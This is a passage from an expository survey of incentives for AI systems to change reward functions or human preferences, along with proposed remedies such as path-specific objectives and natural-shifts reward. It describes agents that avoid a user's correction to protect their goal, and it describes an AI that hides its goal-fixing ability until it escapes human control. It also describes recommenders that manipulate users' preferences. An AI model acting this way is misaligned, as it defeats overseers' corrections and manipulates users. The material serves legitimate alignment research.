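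To see how each agent compares its options, suppose there is one rock and one diamond. Objects in the goal earn points for ten steps if the agent takes the direct route, eight if it goes around the user, and seven if it steps on the diamond square first. These numbers are invented, and each entry is the total the agent predicts.

| Route | Ordinary agent | TI-considering agent | TI-ignoring agent |
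|---|---|---|---|
| Past the user | 10 | −10 | 10 |
| Around the user | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Over the diamond square | 14 | 0 | 7 |

The ordinary agent tampers. Once diamonds also count +1, it collects both objects and earns 2 points a step for seven steps.

The TI-considering agent walks around the user because it foresees that a corrected version of itself would put a diamond in the goal, which its current reward function scores at −1 per step. It would take the detour even if that left no time to score, because 0 is better than −10. It also avoids the diamond square, because otherwise its later self would add a diamond that cancels out the rock.

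The TI-ignoring agent expects to push a rock into the goal, so it takes the direct route to maximize the number of scoring steps. When the user corrects it on the way, it replans and pushes the diamond instead.

These results are predictions about perfect planners, not findings from training, and they match what Everitt and colleagues derive for optimal agents in the full grid. The TI-ignoring agent does the right thing partly because of the layout. It doesn't seek correction, so if the user stood in a far corner, it would push rocks until the end. If the diamond square lay on the shortest route, it would walk over that just as readily.

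A late correction can also waste work, because the TI-ignoring agent may already have filled the goal with rocks and then has to clear them out to make room for diamonds. An agent that expected the correction could have avoided this, but the TI-ignoring agent never plans for corrections.

### When the guarantees hold

Everitt and colleagues claim that a TI-considering agent's only reason to influence its reward function is to preserve it, and that a TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence it at all. In this context, preserving the function means making sure that whatever is best under the later function is also best under the present one. Doubling every reward would be acceptable. The claims depend on assumptions that are easy to overlook:

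- **The reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions.** This fails if others can inspect it, because the agent might then adopt a more cooperative goal to win their trust.
- **Rewards depend on the state of the world, not on which reward function the agent holds at the time.** A function that paid a bonus for switching to another function would break this.
- **The reward function carries no information about how the world works.** This fails if the user's reaction to a change would tell the agent something useful. Only the claim about TI-considering agents needs this assumption.

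The training algorithm may also affect which kind of agent developers get. Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming that the agent will next take the action that looks best, while a related method, SARSA, uses the action the agent actually takes next. SARSA's estimates therefore include the effect of a correction that changes what the agent does next. For this reason, Everitt and colleagues suggest that some versions of SARSA may produce TI-considering agents and that Q-learning may produce TI-ignoring ones. If so, developers choosing an algorithm could also be choosing, without realising it, whether the agent protects its goal or accepts corrections.

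### The same problem in economics

Economists had studied similar choices in people for decades. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considers a consumer who spreads a fixed stock of goods over time and gives less weight to later satisfaction. As distant dates come closer, their weights change, and the consumer may abandon the original plan even though nothing unexpected has happened. Strotz proves that the consumer will always stick to the plan only if the weight shrinks by the same proportion with each extra unit of delay, as $\gamma^t$ does. Everitt and colleagues' 2016 model discounts this way, so its agents change their plans only when their reward function changes.

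With other kinds of discounting, an agent can change its mind while its code stays the same, so protecting a preference can require changing the code. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) gives the example of an agent that divides a reward $t$ days away by $1+t$. On Monday it compares 16 on Tuesday with 30 on Wednesday. These are worth 8 and 10 to it, so it plans to wait. On Tuesday they are worth 16 and 15, so it takes the 16. To protect Monday's preference, the agent would have to change its formula, for example by dividing by $1+t+m$, where $m$ is the number of days since the change. On Tuesday the options would then still be worth 8 and 10.

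Strotz describes three kinds of behaviour. People who don't notice the problem keep making plans and breaking them. Those who do notice can bind themselves in advance, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him up, or they can choose the best plan among those they will follow, which Strotz calls consistent planning. Robert Pollak clarified these ideas in 1968 by distinguishing a "naive" planner, who doesn't foresee the change, from a "sophisticated" one, who foresees it but can't commit.

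Alice's cooking lesson can illustrate all three. Tonight she scores the lesson at 1, a salad on either evening at 3, and cooking tomorrow at 8. Taking the lesson would lower her score for cooking to 0.

| Strategy | Tonight | Tomorrow | Total by tonight's scores | Tomorrow evening by tomorrow's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive planning | Lesson | Salad | 4 | 3 |
| Consistent planning | Salad | Salad | 6 | 3 |
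| Binding | Lesson | Cooking | 9 | 0 |

The naive assistant wastes the lesson, and the sophisticated one skips it because it foresees the waste. An assistant that could commit itself, perhaps by blocking tomorrow's deliveries, would do best by tonight's scores, but tomorrow's Alice would be worse off.

The TI-ignoring agent is a naive planner and the TI-considering agent a sophisticated one. *Who Are I* (2021) treats consistent planning as a game between a person's selves at different times, whose solution is a plan that no self wants to depart from. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) solves such a game by working backwards, as the TI-considering agent does. Naive and sophisticated planners choose alike when one decision remains, because no later self can interfere, but they can choose differently when two or more remain.

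But foresight doesn't always change what someone does. Pollak found that naive and sophisticated consumers behave identically if their satisfaction grows with the logarithm of what they consume. Suppose such a consumer has 33 units for three days and uses Miller and Yampolskiy's weights of 1, ½ and ⅓. A naive consumer plans to consume 18, 9 and 6, but revises the plan on the second day and ends up consuming 18, 10 and 5. A sophisticated consumer foresees the revision but still does best by consuming 18 on the first day, and so also ends up consuming 18, 10 and 5.

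In these examples, discounting causes the change of mind, so it would happen whatever the person did. Peter Hammond's 1976 work on changing tastes includes a case closer to an agent that changes its own goal. A person most wants to try an addictive drug and then stop, but would want to continue after trying it. The naive planner tries the drug and ends up addicted, which was originally the worst outcome, while the sophisticated planner never starts.

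People and machines may differ most in how readily they bind themselves. Strotz bound himself by taking his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although this meant forgoing interest. He thought people seldom bind themselves because they are unsure what they will want and what opportunities they will have, so they prefer to keep their options open. A TI-considering agent has less reason for such caution, because it considers what it may want later only to predict how it will act. It may also have easy ways to bind itself, such as walking around the user in the grid world.

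Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that an advanced AI could constrain its later self by rewriting that self's goal or reducing its intelligence or information. It might also wait until people no longer controlled it to fix its preferences, to avoid revealing that it could change them. They test none of this, but their examples show that an agent could protect its goal in ways its developers might not recognise as resistance.

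### Protecting a goal or accepting correction

Everitt and colleagues say that the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let users change it. A TI-considering agent guards against software faults and malicious edits, but it avoids legitimate corrections for the same reason, so this design is attractive only if the designers are confident that they got the function right. A TI-ignoring agent accepts corrections, but it would accept malicious edits too, so people have to protect the reward function themselves. While developers are still finding mistakes in their reward functions, the TI-ignoring agent seems safer, even though it wastes some work.

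The choice also matters when the reward function represents a person. Suppose natural Bob's brother is coming to convert him. A TI-considering assistant foresees that after the conversion it would show Bob conspiracy theories, which natural Bob scores at −100 a step. It therefore has a reason to keep the brother away and lock in Bob's present preferences. A TI-ignoring assistant expects to keep doing nothing, at 10 points a step, whether or not the brother comes, so it has no reason to interfere.

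The guarantee for TI-ignoring agents is weaker, however, when the preferences belong to a person. It assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, but a person's preferences also affect what that person does. A TI-ignoring assistant that looks at least two steps ahead therefore still has a reason to frighten the man who drank less water than he wanted to.

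## Objectives that remove the gain from changing preferences

The assistant that frightened the man into drinking more water scored the result by his original preferences, but changing him still raised the score because he drank more when he was more anxious. A long-horizon objective can therefore reward changing a person's preferences in two ways. The changed person may give higher scores, or may behave in ways that score higher under other preferences, such as the original ones. Several methods keep the long horizon and try to remove these gains, mostly by basing the score on the person who would have existed without the system instead of the person it would produce.

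### Scoring by the preferences people would have had

Natural-shifts reward scores each step by the cognitive states the person might have been in at that step if the system had always done nothing, weighted by their probabilities:

$$U_{\text{NS}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\sum_{\theta}P(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})\,R_\theta(t)$$

Initial reward can lock people in because it ignores every later change of mind. Natural-shifts reward ignores only the changes that the system causes.

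Influenced Bob is a good test, because he recovers after one step of inaction. Over three steps, his natural course is influenced, natural, natural.

| What the system does | Real-time reward | Initial reward | Natural-shifts reward | Bob follows his natural course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing three times | −80 | −300 | −80 | Yes |
| One conspiracy theory, then nothing twice | 10 | −100 | 120 | No |
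| Three conspiracy theories | 300 | 300 | −100 | No |

Natural-shifts reward favours showing Bob one conspiracy theory and then stopping. It scores the first step by the preferences of influenced Bob, who likes the theory. It scores the other two steps by natural Bob's preferences, although the real Bob is still influenced at the second step and would like another theory. The objective removes the lock-in, but Bob recovers one step late.

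The result depends on working out Bob's natural course once, at the start. If the system instead recalculates it at every step, it finds that Bob is influenced now and would recover by the next step, so it shows him one theory and plans to stop. At the next step Bob is still influenced, so the calculation gives the same answer and the system never stops. Carroll and colleagues list this outcome in their results for systems that replan. Similarly, the system showing political videos would stop at extremity 1 with a baseline fixed at the start, but would keep increasing the viewer's extremity with an updated baseline. Fixing the baseline, however, requires someone to predict how a person would develop unaided over the whole interaction.

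If the person would not have changed without the system, natural-shifts reward is the same as initial reward and has the same faults. The system still shows the trusting reader clickbait and pushes Derek into poetry. It also still earns more reward by frightening the man who drinks too little, because the formula replaces his scores but not his behaviour.

### Cutting the path through preferences

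Farquhar and colleagues propose path-specific objectives, which replace the person's preferences everywhere in the calculation, including where they affect behaviour.

"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" divides the state of the world into a robust part, $S$, and a delicate part, $Z$. A part is delicate if it is subtle, meaning it is hard to specify a reward for, and manipulable, meaning deliberate action can easily make it worse. Political beliefs are an example, since there may be no defensible way to rank them, or designers may not trust themselves to do it. A market price can be subtle because the law may forbid a trading program to aim at it, and a reward function can be subtle because an agent that can alter it may also alter any penalty for doing so.

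The causal diagram has a robust state, a delicate state, an action and a reward at each step. The action and both parts of the state affect both parts of the next state. Both parts of the state also affect the reward. An assistant's message can therefore change a man's anxiety ($Z$), his anxiety can change how much he drinks ($S$), and his drinking can change the reward.

For a single decision, the diagram allows an instrumental control incentive over $Z$ exactly when a directed path runs from the action through $Z$ to the reward. To remove such paths, Farquhar and colleagues delete every arrow into later delicate states from the present or later actions, or from the robust state. Deleting only the arrow from $Z$ to the reward would leave the path through the man's drinking. Arrows from the robust state have to be deleted too because an action could otherwise change the world, which could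 then change the person.

In practice, the agent picks a default action $\bar a$, works out how the delicate state would develop after it, and puts that development into the calculation for every action it considers:

$$\max_a\;\mathbb{E}\left[\,\mathcal{U}\left(a,\pi,Z_{\bar a}\right)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is total reward, $\pi$ is the policy the agent expects to follow afterwards, and $Z_{\bar a}$ is the delicate state that would have followed the default action. In this calculation, the man wants two units of water and drinks one whatever the assistant says, so the assistant gains nothing by frightening him.

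The agent can still respond to preferences that change for other reasons. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent could push them into a river. An ordinary agent does so. The path-specific agent calculates as if the person will stay on the path, so it goes the long way. If the person has already fallen in, it takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues also tested a version of the path-specific agent that acted at random 10% of the time and so sometimes pushed the person in by accident. It averaged about 1.4 points, or 0.9 after a penalty of 11 for each push, while the ordinary agent scored −1 with the same penalty.

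That flexibility makes sense in the ice cream example but less so in Bob's. The agent takes the current delicate state as given at each decision, so once Bob is influenced, it keeps showing him conspiracy theories. This keeps him influenced, a side effect the method does not prevent.

### Which baseline, and who can check it

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate the undisturbed delicate state. The most principled is to simulate how it would have developed under a trusted default policy. If nobody can simulate the whole system, designers can use a rule for how preferences tend to develop, or hold preferences fixed as they are now. Holding them fixed works only if little change is likely. Current-reward evaluation does the same with an agent's reward function, so Farquhar and colleagues treat it as a special case of their method.

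Even with a perfect diagram, designers usually can't use experiments to measure the quantity required by the objective, except for effects one step ahead. Suppose a feed recommends a cooking video, and the user then joins a cooking forum. The forum brings the user back to the site, which raises reward, and it also changes their tastes. To score the recommendation, the designer must know how much the user would engage if they had joined the forum but had the tastes of someone who had not. No trial can put the same person in both positions, so collecting more ordinary data won't help. Designers can instead calculate the answer in a simulation or by making further assumptions about how the two effects are related.

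Even a wrong estimate leaves no directed path from the action through the preferences, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on anything the agent's action affects. The agent may serve people badly because it misjudges what they would have wanted, but it gains nothing by making them want something else. Designers also have to observe at least part of someone's psychological state. And they have to decide what counts as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision.

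### A feed that still drifts

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, where selecting the most accurate recommenders had made users' interests drift faster. They treated interests as delicate but loyalty as robust, on the view that a feed may fairly win loyalty through good service. They then changed the score used for selection, so that it rated each recommender as if users' interests had followed a baseline instead of responding to its recommendations. They tried three baselines:

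- **Frozen interests:** users' interests stay as they were at the start.
- **A random recommender:** interests develop as they would if users saw articles chosen at random.
- **A simple rule:** each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more attractive at every step.

The experiment used 100 random seeds, with 2,000 steps per run. All three baselines reduced the drift in interests by the end of training, and the random recommender did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy was about the same as without the change, and training took less than 15% longer. Loyalty still shifted just as much, as intended. Context swapping, Krueger and colleagues' own remedy, eventually led to more drift.

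Interests drifted under every method, even when the recommender chose articles at random, because the simulated users always become more interested in what they see. An accurate recommender causes drift because it shows the same topics more often. In Farquhar and colleagues' terms, these users' interests are not stable, because behaviour that isn't aimed at changing them still changes them. They illustrate the difference between accidental and deliberate change with an example from computer security. Making people type "Delete my_repo" before deleting their files prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker, while asking for a secret password guards against both. Path-specific objectives remove the incentive to act like the attacker, but accidental changes can still happen, so these objectives are enough only if such changes are rare or mild.

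### Penalising the shift

If side effects are the remaining problem, designers can penalise the preference shift itself, whether or not the system gains by it. Carroll and colleagues did this in their 2022 recommender simulation. They called a course of preferences "safe" if they trusted it not to be especially harmful, and they used two: the preferences users started with, and the preferences users would have developed with random recommendations. Random recommendations stood in for an untestable ideal in which users can see all available content and choose freely among it.

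Their penalty is the gap between how well content suits users' current preferences and how well it suits the safe ones. Subtracting the two gaps gives, after rescaling, an objective with three terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat r_t(u_t)+\nu_1\,\hat r_t(u_0)+\nu_2\,\hat r_t(u_t^{\text{rnd}})\right]$$

Here $\hat r_t(u)$ is how engaging someone with preferences $u$ would find the content chosen at step $t$. The three sets of preferences are the user's current ones, the starting ones, and those that random recommendations would have produced. The researchers gave all three equal weight, which amounts to subtracting a third of each gap.

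The scores below run from −10 to 10. For the last column, the researchers trained the system on a model of users learned from past interactions, as a real company would have to.

| Preferences used to score the content | Long horizon, no penalty | Single step, penalty | Long horizon, penalty | Long horizon, penalty, learned user model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's at each step | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 | 5.48 |
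| The user's at the start | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 | 5.61 |
| Those under random recommendations | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 | 4.43 |

With the penalty, the long-horizon system showed users content that suited their original preferences far better. A plot shows that users' preferences also stayed closer to both safe courses. The penalised long-horizon system did better than the penalised single-step one on both safe measures, so looking ahead helped once the objective penalised the shift.

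Part of this success is built in, because the researchers judged the systems by the three scores that the penalised ones were trained to maximise. The results show that the penalty changes the systems' behaviour as intended, but they don't show that users are better off. The penalised long-horizon system's content suited users' original preferences better than their current ones (6.21 against 5.28). Presumably some users' preferences had changed while the system kept serving the old ones. Carroll and colleagues say they don't want a system that tries to keep preferences static.

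They describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it was about 30%, and it left the system below the 5.71 that an unpenalised single-step system achieved. A platform paid for engagement has little reason to accept that loss. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) considers what users can do when the platform does not change its objective. In its model, a deliberate "system 2" decides whether to engage, and an impulsive "system 1" determines for how long. Someone who wants calm music while working may also love a singer whose songs are distracting. The platform earns more by playing the singer, because the user listens for longer. If system 2 always engages, the platform has no incentive to offer calm music, so the user would have to withhold engagement to change what it plays. The same user may want the singer in the evening, so if designers froze preferences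 at a baseline taken during working hours, that baseline would be wrong a few hours later.

The last column of the table is somewhat reassuring about estimating the baseline. Training on a learned user model only slightly reduced the penalised system's performance. The learned model also estimated the sum of that system's three scores accurately, at 15.15 when the true sum was 15.52. It again overestimated the sum for the unpenalised system, at 7.17 when the true sum was 3.36, probably because this system took users into states that the old records barely covered. If so, the estimates are least reliable for the systems that developers most need to identify.

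When the researchers deliberately gave the model a wrong rule for how people choose among items, it still predicted preferences fairly well but became worse at predicting choices. Real developers can observe choices, so they could notice from the worse predictions that their rule was wrong.

### Forbidding influence altogether

Carroll and colleagues also consider a stricter objective, constrained real-time reward. The system maximises real-time reward, but only among policies that leave the person's natural course exactly as it was:

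$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_t}(t)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi)=P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})$$

For influenced Bob over three steps, the system has to do nothing at the first two steps so that he recovers on time. At the third step, natural Bob prefers inaction. The total is −80, compared with 120 for the policy under natural-shifts reward, by that objective's own scoring, and 300 for the policy under unconstrained real-time reward. The constraint still gives a good result here. It also leaves Derek alone and, if ordinary news counts as doing nothing, gives the reader ordinary news.

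As written, though, the constraint covers preferences only up to step $H-1$, so it misses the change caused by the last action. Over three steps, a feed could show news twice and then clickbait, for 13 points instead of 12, without violating the constraint. Carroll and colleagues list showing news at every step as the best policy, which is correct only if the constraint also covers $\theta_H$.

The larger difficulty is that the constraint rules out so much that, in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, inaction is the only policy it leaves as optimal. The problem would be worse for real systems, since almost anything a chatbot tells someone will change their beliefs a little, and an exact equality doesn't allow even small changes. Permitting a limited amount of influence would help, but someone would then have to choose the limit and how to measure influence. Carroll and colleagues make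 that choice through the weights in their 2022 penalty.

### Learning a goal that the agent cannot steer

All these methods assume that somebody knows the relevant preferences. But an agent often has to learn them while it acts, and its actions can then influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that would prevent this influence.

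They describe a learning process as a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions, given everything the agent has done and observed. The process is unriggable if no policy changes the reward function that the agent should expect to end up with. Let $h$ be a complete history of actions and observations, and $\bar R_h$ the average of the candidate reward functions after that history, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if, from any point in the interaction,

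$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\,\bar R_h\quad\text{is the same for every policy }\pi$$

A reward-learning process is uninfluenceable if the correct reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can discover but not alter. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the agent can still influence some unriggable ones.

For example, an agent playing chess learns from a coin flip whether it will be rewarded for a win by white or a win by black. The same flip determines which side it plays, so normally it is rewarded for winning. Before the flip, it can press a switch that reverses which side's win is rewarded but not which side it plays. Each reward still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent presses the switch anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

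The constraint on real-time reward has the same weakness, since it also compares probabilities. Suppose chance alone would decide, with equal odds, whether Bob woke up natural or influenced tomorrow, and the system could swap the two outcomes. The constraint would allow the swap because the odds would stay equal, even though the swap would change who Bob became in every case. *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (Armstrong, 2020) relates these definitions to Everitt and Hutter's work on reward tampering. In a comment on it, Ryan Carey guesses that a process is unriggable if the agent's decision has no effect on it on average, and uninfluenceable if the decision has no effect on it in any individual case.

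Armstrong, Leike and colleagues tested the difference with an agent that asks its parents whether to become a banker or a doctor. In a small grid world, money is worth 10 points to a banker and a stethoscope is worth 1 point to a doctor. Each move subtracts 0.1 points. The standard agent adopts the career named by the first parent it asks, and splits its reward between the two careers if it asks neither. A "counterfactual" agent adopts the career its mother would have named if it had gone straight to her, regardless of what it actually does. The researchers treated that career as the correct goal and trained each agent 1,000 times.

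| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Its true score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Avoids asking and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answers either way, independently | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both agree, with either answer equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

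The process is riggable in the top two rows. In the first, the standard agent wastes four moves asking a question whose answer it already knows, because its goal is set to banking only after it hears the answer. In the second, it avoids a question because it would not like the answer. In the third row, the process is unriggable, but the agent can still influence it by choosing whom to ask, and it asks the closer parent instead of the right one. The standard agent's learning process is uninfluenceable only in the last row, where the parents always agree.

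The counterfactual trick can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues explain it using the example of an envelope. If an agent is told to maximise whatever reward someone writes in the envelope in an hour's time, it can write its own. If it is instead told to maximise the reward that someone *would have* written had the agent never been turned on, it gains nothing by writing one. Applied to Bob, this means using the preferences he would have had without the system, much as natural-shifts reward does. The agent can't alter those preferences, but it can't observe them either, so someone has to supply an estimate.

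Armstrong and colleagues also point out that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. Designers therefore have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". A developer who expects to make mistakes may prefer to keep the ability to correct them, but then has to protect that ability from the agent in some other way. The properties also guarantee less than they seem to, since a process that faithfully learns the wrong fact is still uninfluenceable.

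### Helpful change earns no credit

Therapy is a harder case for these methods than conspiracy theories, because therapy is meant to change preferences. Suppose Charlie endorses his unhealthy patterns of thought and, to use invented numbers, scores a reassuring session at 6 and a challenging one at 2. After one challenging session, he would score challenging sessions at 9 and reassuring ones at 3. Without the chatbot, he would stay as he is.

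Over three sessions, real-time reward favours challenging Charlie, by 20 to 18. Natural-shifts reward favours reassurance, by 18 to 6, because it doesn't evaluate the challenge using the preferences of the Charlie who benefits from it. A path-specific objective that treats his outlook as delicate also favours reassurance. The constraint forbids the first challenging session because it would take him off his natural course. The same calculation that protected natural Bob from the conspiracy theories also keeps Charlie from therapy that he would come to value.

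If Charlie would have questioned his thinking after the first session anyway, natural-shifts reward would do better. It would favour reassuring him once and then challenging him twice, for a total of 24, whereas initial reward would favour reassuring him throughout. So natural-shifts reward can take account of progress that someone would have made alone, but it doesn't reward causing progress.

Designers could choose a better baseline than inaction. Farquhar and colleagues prefer a trusted default policy, which for Charlie might be the treatment a good human therapist would give. The chatbot would then serve Charlie as he would be after that treatment. But if there is no therapist, the real Charlie gets sessions suited to someone he has not become, and the chatbot still gets no reward for helping him become that person.

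Designers could also protect fewer preferences. A language tutor might treat a pupil's political views as delicate but leave their enthusiasm for French open to influence, just as Farquhar and colleagues' feed was free to win loyalty. This seems the most practical answer for a tool with a narrow purpose, but it helps much less with a general assistant, which may discuss French, politics and marriage with the same person. Designers could instead allow any influence that every version of the person approves of, but the original Charlie scores the challenging sessions lower than the reassuring ones, so he might not approve.

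## How much say past, present and future preferences should have

Charlie wants reassurance now but would come to value being challenged. Whether his chatbot should challenge him depends on how much say his present and future preferences should each have. People face the same question without AI, because having a child or moving abroad can change what they value. Philosophers have offered several answers, which differ over which self's scores to count.

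### Present aims and future lives

Under Derek Parfit's present-aim theory, as Carroll and colleagues describe it, people act rationally when they pursue the aims they have now, without giving special weight to aims they will have later. Carroll and colleagues consider this roughly equivalent to initial reward, possibly with replanning. The would-be poet is a problem for the theory, since he follows his present aim into a life he hates. A defender can reply that present aims may include being happy later and that the poet cares more about poetry, but this protects only people who already care about who they will become.

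Parfit contrasts this with the self-interest theory, on which people should do what will be best for them in the long run, even when it conflicts with their present desires. Carroll and colleagues can't match this theory to a single objective, because "best in the long run" is not specific enough.

Bykvist's view is that the people we could become should each judge their own world, which gives future selves much more say. If only those judgements counted, the system should influence Bob, because influenced Bob's 100 per step is more than natural Bob's 10. The earlier objection still applies, since the influence produced influenced Bob's judgement, but the objection is weaker when people make such choices for themselves.

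### Weighing the selves

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, gives every self a share of the say. Pettigrew wrote the book after a long time deciding whether to adopt a child, and argues that someone in that position should think of themselves as a collective of selves with different values. Each self puts a value on a whole possible life, and the person decides by a weighted average:

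$$G(h)=\sum_i w_i\,u_i(h)$$

Here $h$ is a possible history, $u_i(h)$ is the value that self $i$ places on the whole history, and $w_i$ is the weight that the present self gives to self $i$. The sum covers only the selves who exist in that history, and the weights add up to 1. Pettigrew (2023) argues in *Nudging for changing selves* that people should give each of their selves some weight unless they find that self's values morally abhorrent. They may owe more to a past self who made sacrifices for them, and may give less weight to a future self they hardly recognise themselves in.

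Suppose natural Bob gives a weight of $w$ to influenced Bob. If the system does nothing, influenced Bob never exists, so each step is worth natural Bob's 10. If it always shows conspiracy theories, both Bobs exist, and each step is worth

$$(1-w)(-100)+w(100)=200w-100$$

Influencing Bob therefore scores higher when $w$ is above 0.55. Pettigrew uses a weight of ¼ in his examples, and at that weight each step is worth −50, so the system should leave Bob alone.

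The horizon makes no difference to this result, because each Bob judges every step. It does matter if the Bob at each step gets equal weight. Over three steps, influenced Bob then has two thirds of the weight, and influence beats inaction by 100 to 30, as it does under real-time reward. Equal weights therefore favour whichever self the system keeps in existence longest, even though they look fair.

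If Bob is already influenced, no weight on his future natural self will make letting him recover the better choice, because keeping him as he is scores 100 per step and letting him recover can't score more than 10. He would have to give a large weight to his earlier natural self. For example, if he gave his present self a weight of 0.2 and divided the rest between his earlier and future selves, the earlier self would need more than 0.56.

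Strong enthusiasm can also make up for a low weight. At a weight of ¼, influencing Bob would still score higher if influenced Bob scored each showing above 340 instead of 100, so a system could gain by making him a fanatic. Pettigrew's theory lets natural Bob give no weight to a self whose values he finds abhorrent. But the system would have to know that he does, and Pettigrew acknowledges that people often haven't settled on any weights.

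Carroll and colleagues raise two further problems. Natural Bob's scores may already reflect how much he cares about being a happy conspiracy theorist, in which case it is unclear why he needs separate weights. And if he reassesses the weights at every decision, his plans can become inconsistent. Pettigrew compares changing weights to choosing on behalf of other people, whose interests we must consider without adopting the weights they would choose. This comparison explains why natural Bob may use his own weights now, but influenced Bob could still use different ones later.

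### Can these choices be rational?

The philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that choices which change the self have a rational basis. Carroll and colleagues trace the argument partly to Ullmann-Margalit, who held that a big decision can change the basis on which someone would judge it. Pettigrew offers his weights as an answer. Paul did not find them convincing, but Carroll and colleagues consider them significant progress.

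An assistant's silence also affects who someone becomes, so waiting for a theory doesn't avoid the problem. Carroll and colleagues point out that people generally help one another acceptably without agreeing on what is best for a changing person. If Paul is right, designers may also have to settle for acceptable choices.

Another approach is to pick one cognitive state, $\theta^*$, and let it judge everything. Carroll and colleagues call this privileged reward:

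$$U_{\text{PR}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta^*}(t)$$

The privileged state may be one that nobody ever reaches. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" appeals to what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and Roderick Firth's ideal observer knows everything. In Bob's case, using natural Bob's preferences as the standard would free influenced Bob, which no amount of weight on his future self's preferences could do.

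But nobody can ask an ideal self for ratings. To recover people's true preferences from flawed feedback, a system would need to learn their biases, and Carroll and colleagues cite work showing that this is impossible in general. Developers can still correct for particular known biases, which may be enough for a tool with a narrow purpose. Choosing the right self to judge by also doesn't guarantee that the person will stay that way, as Derek's lost ambition shows.

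### Does approval make a change legitimate?

Designers could ask whether people approve of a change instead of combining everyone's scores. Much of the discussion concerns nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any options. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people would judge themselves better off afterwards. Pettigrew interprets this as the judgment they would make if they had all the relevant evidence, unlimited time to reflect and no irrational biases.

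These conditions would help if influenced Bob enjoyed conspiracy theories only because he believed them, but they would help less if his values had changed, because then he might have no mistake to correct. Paul and Sunstein raised this concern about the test in 2019. In one of Pettigrew's examples, the government nudges someone who prefers a child-free life into adopting. The new parent comes to love the child and is glad of the nudge, so the nudge passes the test.

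Asking for approval both before and after would block that nudge, but Pettigrew gives a second case that gets through. These are the values each self places on the two lives:

| Case | Child-free life, before | Parent's life, before | Child-free life, after adopting | Parent's life, after adopting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy parent | 12 | 8 | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent | 120 | 128 | 8 | 12 |

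The unhappy parent prefers having a child both before and after the nudge, but goes from a life worth 120 to one worth 12. Pettigrew therefore requires the weighted averages to favour the nudge at both times. With three quarters of the weight on the present self, life as a parent is worth 99 to this person beforehand, which is less than 120, so the nudge fails this test.

| Test | Natural Bob becomes influenced | Happy parent | Unhappy parent |
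|---|---|---|---|
| Approval afterwards | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Approval before and after | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Weighted approval before and after | Fails | Passes | Fails |

The weighted test allows the happy parent's nudge, which originally seemed wrong, because that life is worth 38 beforehand and a child-free one is worth 12. Pettigrew accepts this result. To block the nudge, the present self would have to give the future parent less than a thirtieth of the weight.

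The weighted test also conflicts with Carroll and colleagues' judgement about the person who scores everything 20 points higher in state B. Both selves reject the influence that leads there. Constant influence is worth 0 per step to the self in A and 20 to the self in B, while constant inaction keeps the person in A and is worth 5. If B has more than a quarter of the weight, influence scores higher than inaction, even though neither self wants it. Applying the reasoning that protects the unhappy parent would therefore mean overriding this person's preferences in both states. Whether that is right depends on whether different selves' scores are comparable.

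Manipulation can pass even a before-and-after test if it happens gradually. The viewer of political videos prefers each stronger video beforehand, and afterwards rates the new level 9 and the old one 6, so each step passes. Yet the original viewer would reject all ten steps together. Designers therefore need to apply the test to the whole sequence, which requires predicting it. Lock-in can also pass the test, because influenced Bob approves of staying as he is both before and after.

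A different test uses people's preferences about their own preferences. Someone may enjoy a drug but wish not to want it, and natural Bob may not want to become a person who enjoys conspiracy theories. But these higher-level preferences can change too. Carroll and colleagues report that the economist David George replied that usually only the lower-level ones change, so welfare can still be judged unless both levels change together. A manipulative system could pass the test by changing both levels.

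Some liberal philosophers similarly hold that people remain autonomous if they endorse their aims after reflecting on how they acquired them. Pettigrew observes that the nudged parent could do this. When a government nudges people who have not settled their aims and would otherwise have settled them differently, he thinks the better objection is that it is abusing its power, as it would be if it put party propaganda in schools. He extends this worry to any actor with great power over a person's life, which could include the provider of an assistant that the person uses all day.

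### A veto for every possible self

Carroll and colleagues propose a rule called ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability". It generalises approval before and after to any number of steps and selves. Let $EU_\theta(\pi)$ be the total reward expected from policy $\pi$, as judged by cognitive state $\theta$ throughout. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

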